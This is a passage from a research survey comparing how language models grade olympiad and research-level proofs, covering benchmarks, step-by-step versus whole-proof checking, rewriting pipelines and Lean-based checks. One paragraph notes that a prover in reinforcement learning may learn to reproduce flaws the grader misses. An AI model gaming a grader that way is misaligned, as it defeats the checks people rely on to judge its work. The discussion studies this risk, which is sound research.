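With longer reasoning, gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 on individual steps rose from 61.5% at the low reasoning setting to 74.6% at the high one. A majority vote among up to 16 quick runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement, as one would expect if quick runs mostly miss the same errors.

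Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had been among the best graders on ProcessBench, with a balanced F1 of 78.3% for locating the first error, but it scored only 37.3% on Hard2Verify. It too passed most wrong steps, yet it rejected 78% of the flawed solutions and 44% of the valid ones. It located the first error correctly in only 28% of the flawed solutions, so in most of those it rejected, the first step it marked wrong was not the first error. Measured only by the share of flawed solutions rejected, it would have looked nearly as good as gpt-oss-120B.

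The drop from 78.3% to 37.3% has several possible causes. Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger provers and more open-ended questions than ProcessBench, and its annotators followed a detailed rule about insufficient support. The two scores don't show how much each difference contributed, but they do show that a high score on ProcessBench is little evidence that a grader can judge olympiad proofs.

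The models' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, which Pandit and colleagues take as a hint that a grader needs some minimum solving ability. Srivatsa and colleagues looked at individual problems, so their findings don't contradict this. A model that is better at mathematics in general may be a better grader, even if solving a particular problem doesn't guarantee that it will find the error in an attempt at it.

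Pandit and colleagues also had the three provers grade their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps that a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly, which they consider a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But the comparison favours checking. If a grader accepts every step without reading it, the share it grades correctly equals the share written correctly. Catching a single error, without rejecting any correct steps, is enough to make the grading share higher.

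### Later scores

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the few later results on Hard2Verify use different procedures. In May 2026 Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini, a newer but small model, eight times with the original step-by-step prompt and counted a step as wrong if any run marked it wrong. The pooled runs found about 90% of the wrong steps, compared with 79% for one run of GPT-5. Pooling also combines the false alarms from every run, so these figures alone don't show that the newer model is more accurate.

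Nie and colleagues returned to older models in October 2026 because they thought the latest ones might simply solve the problems. They asked GPT-5-mini for 16 holistic verdicts on each solution and set the number of votes needed for rejection so that no valid solution failed. With this threshold, the model rejected 82.9% of the flawed solutions. In the original tests, a single run with step-level labels had rejected the same share, but also 19% of the valid solutions. Nie and colleagues chose the threshold on the benchmark itself, so their result is somewhat better than it would be on new proofs. Even so, it suggests that step labels may not account for everything a step-level grader achieves.

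Small models are still weak at this task. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a way to make a grader more or less strict by adjusting its internal activity. With this method, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 33.4% on Hard2Verify.

### How reliable the labels are

As graders improve, more of their disagreements with human labels may come from annotators' mistakes. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, examined such disagreements by hand. They used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad-level solutions with human marks, and counted a solution as valid only if it received all 7 points. Their graders checked each solution first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts, and rejected it if any check found an error.

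The audit covered solutions that a grader had rejected although the human markers had given them full marks. Huang and colleagues sorted the objections into three groups:

| Grader | Rejections reviewed | Baseless objection | Minor error | Critical error in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

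GPT-5 was right and the human label was wrong in 9 of its 20 apparent false rejections. Another 9 depend on how strict the grading should be, because they involve typos or easily fixed slips. Only 2 were baseless. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 apparent false rejections were baseless, so the human labels were a fairly good record of its mistakes. A benchmark can be accurate enough to rank weak graders and still understate how good the strong ones are. Huang and colleagues conclude that the existing benchmarks are no longer reliable for the most capable models.

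The audit was small, and the people who judged the objections had developed the grading method. Flaws that both the markers and the grader missed would also never have come up for review, and any such flaws would make the actual false acceptance rate higher than the measured one. The corrected error rates could therefore be better or worse than the published figures, depending on how many flaws both missed.

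The audit also does not show how many of Hard2Verify's labels are wrong. Hard2Verify had stricter rules and more rounds of review, but it has only 42 solutions labelled valid, so a few wrong labels would matter a great deal. If three of the six such solutions that GPT-5 rejected were really flawed, its false rejection rate would fall from 14% to 8%. The annotators also used language models as an aid, which may have introduced errors. If the aid missed the same flaws as the grader, the labels would make the grader look more accurate than it is.

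Huang and colleagues responded by building a further test set in which strong models wrote the solutions and GPT-5 labelled them. The set can be used to compare weaker graders, but it can't show whether a new grader is better than GPT-5, because every disagreement between the two would count as the new grader's error.

### Proofs that nobody wrote to fool the grader

A labelled benchmark consists of fixed proofs, written in this case by language models that were trying to solve the problem and received no feedback from the graders under test. During reinforcement learning, however, the prover adapts to the grader. GPT-5 accepted 10 of the 158 flawed solutions in Hard2Verify, or about 6%, but this score does not show whether those ten share a feature that a prover could learn to reproduce. If they do, the false acceptance rate in training could end up far above 6%. If they are unrelated oversights,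 it may stay low for longer.

Even without such pressure, the graders' error rates depend on which model wrote the proof. Pandit and colleagues found that all three proprietary graders they compared most easily caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest prover. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of wrong steps in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The way researchers select solutions makes these benchmarks differ even more from training. Pandit and colleagues kept 200 of the 240 solutions that three provers wrote for 80 problems, and the solutions they removed included some with a few long, dense steps. Zheng and colleagues dropped the solutions on which their experts couldn't agree. Both choices are sensible for a benchmark that needs clear labels. But a prover in training can write long, dense steps or arguments whose first error is debatable, and it will do so more often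 if the grader tends to accept them.

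## Experiments that change only how the grader reads and answers

Benchmark scores mostly compare different models. Measuring what step-level grading contributes requires giving the same model the same proofs and changing only how it reads them or what it must answer. Five groups ran experiments close to this in 2025 and 2026. Graders that examined a proof in parts usually accepted fewer flawed proofs. Where the results also cover valid proofs, these graders tended to reject more of them, and stricter or repeated checks of the whole proof had much the same effect.

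### Naming the first error or labelling every step

Pandit and colleagues had 23 language models grade the Hard2Verify solutions with two prompts. The models either identified the first error directly or labeled every step, in which case the first step marked wrong counted as their answer. Balanced F1 for locating the error was higher with step labels for 12 models and lower for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5% to 62.8%, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2% to 33.6%.

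Pandit and colleagues suspect that having to label every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps strong models and can hurt weak ones. Their detailed results only partly fit this explanation. The published scores are enough to separate the valid solutions accepted from the errors correctly located:

| Grader | Valid solutions accepted, of 42: first-error prompt | Same, step labels | Right step named, of 158: first-error prompt | Same, step labels |
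|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 36 | 99 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 34 | 83 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 | 38 | 63 | 67 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 | 41 | 48 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18 | 38 | 16 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten-point gain came entirely from accepting 12 more valid solutions. It named the right step slightly less often than before. With step labels, 19 of the 23 models accepted more valid solutions, but only 10 correctly located more errors.

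This is the opposite of what the all-steps calculation suggests, since more judgments should mean more false alarms. But here the model writes all its labels in one call, so they aren't independent. The wording may also matter, because the task in the first-error prompt is to "identify the first incorrect step in the solution", which suggests that there is one, and the prompt mentions only later that all the steps may be correct.

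The grader has to give a location under both prompts, so the experiment can't show whether localization works better than a holistic verdict. It also doesn't show which prompt leads to less false acceptance, because the first-error score counts a rejection at the wrong step as a miss.

### Giving each step its own call

A model that labels every step in one call can still check some of them superficially. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA-led study, tried to prevent this by asking about one step at a time. The grader, gpt-oss-120B, first divided the proof into steps, then judged each one in a new prompt with that step highlighted. The method accepted a proof only if every step passed. For comparison, the same model judged each proof as a whole.

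Mahdavi and colleagues tested step-by-step judging on 429 model-written competition proofs that experts had marked out of 7, and counted proofs with 6 or 7 points as valid. Precision (the share of accepted proofs that are valid) rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but recall (the share of valid proofs accepted) fell from 78.5% to 36.4%, and accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.1%.

These figures imply that on this test the step-level format reduced false acceptance, as its proponents hope, from about 7.9% to 1.2%, or from roughly 26 flawed proofs to 4. But false rejection rose from 21.5% to 63.6%. Accuracy fell by only four points because nearly four fifths of the proofs were flawed. The factor $J$, by which random grader errors shrink the learning signal in training, would fall from 0.71 to 0.35.

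Mahdavi and colleagues attribute the loss to the all-steps rule. Even a fairly accurate grader can cause such a loss, since a false-alarm rate of 5% per step is enough to reject 64% of valid 20-step proofs. The labels may also have contributed. A proof with 6 points has lost one for some flaw, and a grader that rejects for any faulty step may reject the proof for that flaw.

### Why another study found a gain

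A few months earlier, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Right Is Not Enough* that judging steps separately works better than judging the whole solution at once. They collected solutions by two open reasoning models to 204 olympiad-level problems, 58 asking for a proof and the rest for a final answer. Graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning. Their grader, ParaStepVerifier, makes one call per step and applies the all-steps rule. Each call includes the whole solution, but the grader checks whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps alone. F1 rose for all four models tested, for example from 75.9% to 83.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 52.9% to 74.3% for QwQ-32B.

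ParaStepVerifier also adds a checklist of common errors, such as circular reasoning and solution by guess. In one solution by guess, a model looking for every $n$ that makes $(2^n-1)(3^n-1)$ a perfect square tries the values from 0 to 6, finds that only 0 works, and concludes without proof that there are no others. Guo and colleagues tested the steps and the checklist separately and together. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the checklist alone raised F1 to 82.8%, nearly all of the gain from using both. Separate steps without the checklist lowered F1 to 73.7%.

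The F1 scores also make it possible to work out false acceptance on the 62 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of the 31 solutions with a final answer had sound reasoning, and the scores correspond to whole numbers of solutions if the 31 proofs were flawed too. On that assumption, the graders accepted this many of the 62 flawed solutions:

| Grader | Whole solution | Separate steps | Whole solution with checklist | Separate steps with checklist |
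|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 28 | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22 | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| o1-mini | 23 | 15 | 28 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

Separate steps reduced false acceptance for three of the four models, with or without the checklist. For the fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, they increased false acceptance when there was no checklist. Similarly, Barkallah and colleagues' grader found fewer errors when it judged each step in its own call. The checklist had a larger effect than separate steps for every model except o1-mini, which accepted more flawed solutions with the checklist.

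Some of the benefit of checking steps separately may come from the wording of the prompt. The whole-solution prompt tells the model to explain "how the proof correctly solves the problem", which assumes that the proof is correct. The single-step prompt tells the model to explain how the step follows or, if it doesn't, to identify the break in logic.

The two studies also compute F1 differently. Guo and colleagues treat flawed solutions as the positive class, and most of their solutions are flawed. Among the 146 solutions to problems with a final answer, 88 had faulty reasoning, so a grader that rejected all 146 without reading them would have an F1 of 75%. This score does little to penalize false rejections, which they don't report separately. Mahdavi and colleagues treat valid proofs as the positive class, and step-by-step judging lowered their F1 from 76.0% to 51.7%. If flawed proofs were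 the positive class, F1 for the same verdicts would drop from about 93% to 91%.

False rejections can also be calculated in one case. The 56 problems from the OpenMathReasoning dataset had 26 flawed and 30 sound solutions. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whole solutions, it rejected 16 of the flawed ones and 9 of the sound ones. When it judged steps separately, which took extra calls, it again rejected 16 flawed solutions but 11 sound ones. With the checklist added to both methods, it rejected 22 flawed and 12 sound solutions when judging whole solutions, and 22 flawed and 10 sound when judging steps. The differences between whole-solution and step-level judging are too small to favour either method.

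Besides the choice of score, the experiments differed in how much the graders could improve. Before any change, gpt-oss-120B accepted 7.9% of the flawed proofs in its test, while QwQ-32B accepted about half of the flawed olympiad solutions. The solutions in Guo and colleagues' dataset were also short, averaging five steps. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, a grader would reject only 23% of valid five-step solutions.

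Guo and colleagues report larger gains on longer solutions. On those with more than nine steps, QwQ-32B's F1 was 66.7% when it judged the whole solution with the checklist and 85.7% when it also judged steps separately. But about three quarters of the solutions had seven steps or fewer, so this result is based on a small number of long solutions, and F1 again gives little weight to false alarms.

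### Halves, then quarters

Huang and colleagues had the model check pieces larger than single steps. In their chunked method, software cuts the proof into blocks of at most a fixed number of lines, and the model checks each block in a separate call. The prompt contains the problem and the complete proof, but tells the model to look for errors only in that block. The grader rejects the proof if any call reports an error. Small blocks are wasteful because the grader makes many detailed checks even when the proof has an obvious mistake that a quick reading would catch.

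Their progressive method therefore starts with a quick reading and looks more closely only at proofs that survive it. For a 40-line proof, it works like this:

1. The model checks the whole proof. If it finds an error, the proof is rejected and the process ends.
2. Otherwise the software cuts the proof into two halves of 20 lines, and the model checks each half in a separate call. An error in either half ends the process.
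3. If both halves pass, the model checks the four quarters of 10 lines each. The proof is accepted if they all pass.

This takes at most seven calls. Blocks have a minimum size, six lines in the main experiments, so that the software doesn't divide short proofs too finely.

On the full IMO-GradingBench, the progressive method raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 0.768 to 0.833 but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 0.917 to 0.850. These scores imply that false acceptance fell from about 34% to 18%, while false rejection rose from 8% to 15%. The true increase in false rejection is probably smaller, because the audit of the labels showed that many of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections were justified.

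Compared with a single reading, the progressive method makes more calls, rejects a proof after any objection, and directs the model's attention to one part at a time. Huang and colleagues also tested a method without the last of these changes, in which the model checks the whole proof 12 times and one objection is again enough for a rejection. The table gives balanced F1 and token use per proof on a 300-solution subset. Token use is expressed in output tokens, with input tokens converted according to their price.

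| Grader | One whole-proof check | Twelve whole-proof checks | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, F1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-mini, tokens | 2,976 | 35,676 | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, F1 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, tokens | 3,089 | 40,666 | 11,680 |

Checking the whole proof repeatedly improved performance as much as checking its parts, so dividing the proof isn't necessary. The improvement does depend on how the verdicts are combined. When Huang and colleagues took a majority vote among whole-proof checks instead of rejecting the proof after any objection, performance hardly changed however many checks they ran.

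Dividing the proof made the improvement five times cheaper for GPT-5-mini and three and a half times cheaper for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Part of the saving comes from stopping early, since the progressive method makes no further calls once a round has found an error, while the 12 whole-proof checks run in parallel and all finish. A grader that ran the whole-proof checks one after another and stopped at the first objection would also save a lot on flawed proofs. Early stopping probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a valid proof that passes every check still needs 12 full readings with whole-proof checking and at most seven calls with the progressive method.

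### Strictness without separate steps

A grader can also become stricter because its instructions demand more justification. Mahdavi and colleagues compared three prompts that each cover the whole proof in one call. The first, which they also used for whole-proof judging in the step-by-step experiment, comes from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts. It has the model accept a proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points, and it lists small mistakes to forgive. The second, adapted from ProcessBench, has the model review the steps in order and stop at the first error. The third, Huang and Yang's olympiad prompt, has the model log every step and accept the proof only if each one is rigorously justified.

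The table gives approximate error rates derived from the published precision and recall on the 429 competition proofs. The last row repeats the result for separate calls.

| Instructions | gpt-oss-120B: false acceptance | gpt-oss-120B: false rejection | Qwen3-30B: false acceptance | Qwen3-30B: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, forgive small mistakes | 8% | 21% | 40% | 9% |
| Steps in order, stop at first error | 9% | 33% | 48% | 13% |
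| Rigorous standard, log of every step | 0.4% | 74% | 5% | 44% |
| One call per step, all must pass | 1.2% | 64% | not tested | not tested |

Telling the model to go through the steps in order led to more false acceptance and more false rejection than the more forgiving whole-proof prompt, both for these two models and for GLM-4.5-Air, the third model tested. Only the prompt with the rigorous standard greatly reduced false acceptance. For gpt-oss-120B, it did so with almost the same number of tokens as the forgiving prompt, about 12,700 per judgment. The rigorous prompt also asks for the log and for a quotation of each faulty passage, so strictness alone may not account for the whole reduction. Still, one call with this prompt can produce about the same tradeoff between false acceptance and false rejection as a separate call for every step.

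To compare separate calls with whole-proof grading at the same false rejection rate, a developer could use the rigorous prompt on a random four fifths of the proofs and the forgiving prompt on the rest. For gpt-oss-120B, this mixture would reject 64% of the valid proofs, as the separate calls do, and accept about 1.9% of the flawed ones, compared with 1.2% for the separate calls. The difference is about two proofs among 335, so the experiment is too small to show whether separate calls find errors that a strict reading of the whole proof would miss.

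*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison for graders that give marks. Mahdavi and colleagues took their 429 proofs from this paper's ProofBench, a set of 435 expert-marked proofs. The graders received a reference solution and a marking scheme, and gave each proof a score from 0 to 7. In the workflow closest to step-by-step judging, the grader first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its key errors, then uses that list to choose a score. Ma and colleagues did not test a workflow that judges the steps one by one.

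Listing the errors before scoring made o4-mini more accurate but the stronger o3 less accurate. The average distance from the experts' score fell from 1.37 points to 1.25 for o4-mini and rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3. Both changes are consistent with a simple shift towards lower marks. In a single pass, o4-mini gave 0.76 points too many on average, and the two-stage workflow reduced this to 0.32. Since o3 had almost no bias in a single pass, lower marks moved it away from the experts, to an average of 0.10 points too few.

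A stricter instruction in a single pass had nearly the same effect as the two-stage workflow. When Ma and colleagues told the graders to follow the marking scheme strictly, o4-mini's average error fell to 1.27 points and o3's rose to 1.10. So the two-stage workflow may have helped o4-mini mostly by lowering its marks, although it also ranked proofs of the same problem somewhat better than the strict instruction did.

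Ma and colleagues also tested a workflow in which the grader marks the proof, criticizes its own assessment and then gives a final verdict. The criticism lowered o3's average error slightly, from 1.11 to 1.06, and the final verdict did not lower it further. For o4-mini, neither stage reduced the error. These experiments measure errors in marks, not false acceptance, so changing a mark from 3 points to 2 affects the measured error even though both marks would mean rejection.

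### What each comparison holds constant

Step-level graders often write much more text than the graders they are compared with, and extra computation can raise scores by itself. Guo and colleagues spent about 2.6 times as much on ParaStepVerifier as on whole-solution verdicts for each of the four models, and never gave the whole-solution grader the larger budget. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning alone raised gpt-oss-120B's score by more than most of the gains Guo and colleagues got from checking steps separately, though the scores aren't directly comparable.

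The experiments control for different things:

| Comparison | Computation | Strictness of the instructions | Rule for combining verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues: first error or step labels | One call each, of any length | Nearly the same definition of an error | Only step labels need a rule |
| Mahdavi and colleagues: whole proof or separate steps | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
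| Mahdavi and colleagues: three prompts for one call | Similar for gpt-oss-120B | Varied on purpose | The same |
| Guo and colleagues: whole solution or separate steps | Not controlled | Same checklist, different wording | Not controlled |
| Huang and colleagues: twelve whole-proof checks or progressive | More for the whole-proof checks | Same policy on minor errors | The same |
| Ma and colleagues: one pass or errors first | Not controlled | Separate test of a strict instruction | No rule needed |

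Huang and colleagues' comparison controls for the most variables, but it tests the effect of reading in parts, not of having to name an error. Both of their prompts require the model to describe the most harmful error before a rejection counts, whether it is checking the whole proof or a quarter of it. To isolate the effect of having to name an error, an experimenter would have to give two graders the same text, token budget and standard of rigour, and require only one of them to identify a faulty step. The experimenter could then adjust the number of votes needed for a rejection, as Nie and colleagues did with their holistic verdicts, until both graders rejected the same share of valid proofs. None of the five groups ran this test.

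## Experiments that first rewrite the proof into checkable units

The graders compared so far read the proof as the prover wrote it. Three systems from 2026 rewrite it first, so that each inference appears next to the facts it depends on. Sun's grader expands every step into a detailed derivation. Barkallah and colleagues' system turns the proof into modules, and FaithSieve, by Wang and colleagues, breaks it into small inferences and tests some of them in Lean. All three did better than a direct reading by the same model. Sun's grader and the modular system accepted fewer flawed proofs, while FaithSieve accepted about as many and improved mainly by rejecting fewer valid ones.

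### Expanding every step

Sun's grader, described earlier, marks each step OPEN, VERIFIED or FLAWED. It sorts what step $i$ relies on into three lists: $\Gamma_i$ (from the proof), $\Sigma_i$ (from the literature) and $\mathcal{T}_i$ (trivial background). The step, which concludes $a_i$, is valid if these lists are sound and

$$\Gamma_i \cup \Sigma_i \vdash_{\mathcal{T}_i} a_i,$$

which means that $a_i$ follows from $\Gamma_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ with only trivial reasoning. For example, the usual proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational contains the step "$a^2$ is even, so $a$ is even". Here $\Gamma_i$ contains "$a^2$ is even" and "$a$ is an integer", and $\Sigma_i$ contains the general fact that an integer with an even square is even.

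For every fact in $\Sigma_i$, the grader must write down the exact statement, a proof or precise source, and the reason it applies. This helps with false theorems that sound standard. One flawed proof in Sun's test concludes that a version of the Euler characteristic is twice as large for a double cover as for the space it covers. The rule is correct for finite complexes, but the proof applies it to infinite ones. A reader who accepts the rule will find nothing wrong with the step, but a grader that has to find a source for it may notice the missing condition.

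The grader checks each supposed flaw a second time, which can keep it from rejecting a valid step. In one run, it marked the proof's series expansion as an error after finding a different version online. It then reopened the step because a different formulation elsewhere doesn't refute the one in the proof.

Sun's 21 test proofs come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose problems from their own research to AI systems. Three simpler graders, also using GPT-5.4, judged the same proofs. A rejection counted as correct only if the grader identified an offending step. The table gives averages over three runs.

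| Grader | Flawed proofs accepted, of 10 | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 | Correct, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, standard prompt | 2.33 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, strict prompt, in OpenAI's Codex agent | 2 | 3.67 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence, in Codex | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Full expansion, in Codex | 0 | 3 | 18 |

The most informative comparison is with the sentence-by-sentence grader, which used the same three labels, also needed a witness to mark a step FLAWED, and also took a second look. It analyzed each step in ordinary prose, without the three lists or the record of outside facts, and got as many proofs right as the full system. The lists seem to have prevented one false acceptance and caused one false rejection, but in a test of this size that could also be chance.

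Sun nevertheless concludes that the ablation "demonstrates" that the constraints are indispensable. The version listed for the ICML conference, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, uses "suggests" instead. The table doesn't support either wording very well. It gives some support to step-by-step grading in general, since both step-level graders beat both whole-proof graders, but the step-level graders also had many more rounds.

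Zero false acceptances out of ten is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a grader that accepts 26% of flawed proofs would still reject ten in a row about one time in twenty. Sun ran the full system ten more times on the hardest flawed proof, after shortening the proof and adding an assumption that had distracted the grader. The system accepted it once. When it marked the bad step FLAWED, it gave the reason that the claim contradicted something established earlier. That was a bad reason, because the step was inside a proof by contradiction, where contradictions are expected.

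Two of the three valid proofs that the grader rejected solve the same problem and divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The grader rejected them because the stated conditions allow those entries to be zero. Specialists assume the entries are positive, as they are for the matrices normally used in this setting. Whether these are false rejections depends on how much a proof may leave to convention.

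A much simpler method did better than all four graders. Sun reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all 21 proofs correctly when prompted to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included online discussions of these problems, and GPT-5.4 could have had the same advantage. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof material, but a model could use material from its training without mentioning it in the log. If neither model was trained on such discussions, a single well-worded prompt can match or beat the full procedure; otherwise, the test is weak evidence of how any of these graders would do on new proofs.

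### Turning the proof into modules

Barkallah and colleagues call their format a pseudo-formal proof. It consists of the modules that their theorem on context length assumes. Each module gives its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary prose and lists the other modules it uses.

One of the paper's examples is a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An early proposition shows that a set $S$ can't contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma uses this as if it had shown that all nonzero elements of $S$ have the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since the set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first condition but not the second. In the original proof, the two passages are so far apart that a reader may misremember the proposition as the stronger claim. The rewritten proof puts the proposition's exact wording next to the lemma's proof, and the grader found the mismatch.

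The pipeline has three stages:

1. Rewriting. A model arranges the proof as a theorem, propositions and lemmas. Its prompt forbids it to repair the argument or add justifications. Further calls compare each module with the original and send back those that differ in meaning. After three attempts the pipeline goes on with the last version, even if the comparison still finds differences.
2. Block checking. The model judges each module in a separate call. It sees the statements of the modules that this one uses, but not their proofs. It may assume that those statements are true, but has to check that their premises hold where the module applies them.
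3. Calibration. A final call gets the original steps, the rewritten proof and all the objections. It decides which objections concern the original and which are artefacts of the rewriting, and then labels the original steps. It may also report errors that the block checks missed.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this pipeline with the direct reading of Hard2Verify described earlier, in which eight pooled runs of GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps. Eight pooled runs of the pipeline with the same model found about as many wrong steps but flagged 28% fewer correct steps per solution. The pipeline also rejected considerably more of the flawed solutions. Its whole-solution precision (the share of rejected solutions that were really flawed) was not consistently better, so it may have accepted fewer flawed solutions partly by rejecting more correct ones.

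Since the direct reading also labelled every step, this comparison tests the rewriting and not the difference between step labels and a holistic verdict.

A run of the pipeline cost almost nine times as much as a direct reading, and about half of that went into rewriting the proof and comparing the result with the original. Barkallah and colleagues argue that spending the same amount on more direct readings doesn't close the gap, because each one adds false alarms along with correct objections. That is true if a single objection is enough to mark a step wrong, but they didn't test any other rule, such as requiring two or three readings to agree.

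### Which stages help

To find out where the improvement comes from, Barkallah and colleagues removed one part of the pipeline at a time, again on Hard2Verify.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the rewrite with the original | Slightly worse than the full pipeline, about a quarter cheaper |
| One call reads the original and the rewrite, with no block checks | Worse than the full pipeline, better than direct reading |
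| Objections from the block checks go straight to the original steps, with no calibration | Worse than direct reading |
| No rewrite, one call per original step with the whole solution | Fewer errors found per run, but more accurate objections |
| No rewrite, one call per original step without the rest of the solution | Worst on both counts |

The last two rows repeat results discussed earlier. The solutions averaged 9.3 original steps and 9.9 modules, so the grader made about the same number of calls in both cases. The number of separate checks therefore can't explain the pipeline's advantage.

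The rewritten proof helped even when the model read all of it at once, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on isolating the modules. The rewrite may help because it states premises that the original leaves implicit.

Without calibration, the block checks produced so many misplaced or mistaken objections that the procedure did worse than not rewriting at all. The calibrator filters these objections, but its prompt also has it grade every original step again, so the pipeline includes another reading of the original solution, guided by a list of suspected errors. The ablations don't test a direct reader whose objections are then reviewed by the same calibrator, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from having a second reviewer.

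### Errors found by authors and referees

Barkallah and colleagues also built two benchmarks from research mathematics. ArxivMathGradingBench contains 100 papers from the preprint server arXiv, with 109 known errors. The papers' authors later posted corrected versions and named a faulty result in the comments. In one comment, the authors write that the proof of Lemma 5 is wrong and that they don't know whether the main result is true. The grader receives the uncorrected paper and must list where it finds errors.

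The pipeline found more of the known errors than direct reading did and raised fewer other objections. On a subset of 35 papers, it also did better than direct reading with both a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4. Even after eight runs, however, each method missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

Grading these papers is closer to a referee's work than grading competition solutions is, but the labels are less informative. A grader gets credit for naming the right lemma even if its objection is nonsense, and gets none for finding a real error that the authors never mentioned. Every paper contains at least one known error, so the benchmark can't measure how often a grader rejects a valid paper.

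FirstProofGradingBench has better labels but is much smaller. It uses solutions from the second round of First Proof, where two or three mathematicians refereed each one. Barkallah and colleagues left out one AI system whose proofs had too many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 3 correct proofs and 13 flawed ones containing 24 errors. Each label includes the faulty passage and an explanation of the error, so a grader has to both locate the error and explain it correctly.

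For this test they used the stronger GPT-5.5 and told it, under both methods, to look up definitions, check every condition of a cited theorem and search for counterexamples. In a single run, the pipeline found 66% of the errors and direct reading found 54%. Of the objections raised, 77% matched a known error with the pipeline and 76% with direct reading.

The difference amounts to about three of the 24 errors. GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched the referees' descriptions, and its decisions were not very reliable. Barkallah and colleagues reviewed eight of the pipeline's objections that GPT-5.5 had counted as matches and disagreed with two. The same mistakes probably raise the score for direct reading too, but a lead of three errors is small compared with this uncertainty. The three correct proofs are too few to estimate the rate of false rejection.

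### Small inferences and Lean

FaithSieve applies Lean to single inferences instead of whole proofs. Wang and colleagues designed it to avoid the two problems described earlier: an automatic prover may bypass the faulty step, and translation into Lean may change what the step claims.

To keep the prover from bypassing a step, FaithSieve first splits the written steps into smaller ones and arranges them in a tree of proof states. Each state consists of the facts available at that point and the current goal, and each edge is one inference. If a proof treats odd and even $m$ separately, the tree has one branch that assumes $m$ is odd and another that assumes $m$ is even. An inference in the odd branch can't use a fact that the proof derived only for even $m$.

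Formal checks are slow, so a language model first gives each inference a suspicion score between 0 and 1. FaithSieve takes the earliest inference that scores above 0.6, along with up to six before it. It then turns each one into an explicit claim, or obligation, whose form depends on the type of inference:

| Inference | What has to be checked |
|---|---|
| New fact | It follows from the facts available before it |
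| New goal | Proving it would be enough to prove the old goal |
| Division into cases | The cases cover every possibility |
| Choice of an example | The example has the required property |

If an inference introduces a fact and also changes the goal, FaithSieve checks the fact and the change of goal separately. Otherwise the new goal could depend on an unverified fact.

A model then translates the obligation into Lean, and another call scores how well the translation matches the original:

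$$S_{\text{faith}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}} \cdot S_{\text{hol}}$$

$S_{\text{prem}}$ and $S_{\text{conc}}$ measure how much of the premises and the conclusion the translation preserves. $S_{\text{hol}}$ is the average of five ratings of the whole statement, such as whether the implication still has the right direction. Suppose a proof says that $a = b$ because $a^2 = b^2$ and both numbers are positive, but the translation omits that $b$ is positive. It keeps two of the three premises, so $S_{\text{prem}}$ is 0.67. If $S_{\text{conc}}$ is 1 and $S_{\text{hol}}$ is 0.8, the total is 0.65. A low score sends the statement back for revision. Without this filter, Lean could refute the altered claim with $a = 1$, $b = -1$, even though the original proof step is valid.

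If the translation passes, an automatic prover tries to prove the claim, or its negation if the step looks wrong. A failed attempt doesn't count as evidence of an error. In one successful case, the task was to write $X^2 + 7$ as a sum of squares of polynomials, and the proof used $X^2 + 2$ and three copies of $-1$. Lean confirmed that this is wrong. At $X = 1$, for instance, $X^2 + 7$ is 8, but the squares add up to 12.

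Finally, FaithSieve combines the evidence and reports the earliest step in the original proof that has a reliable objection. If no step has one, a language model reviews all the findings and gives the verdict.

### What FaithSieve improves

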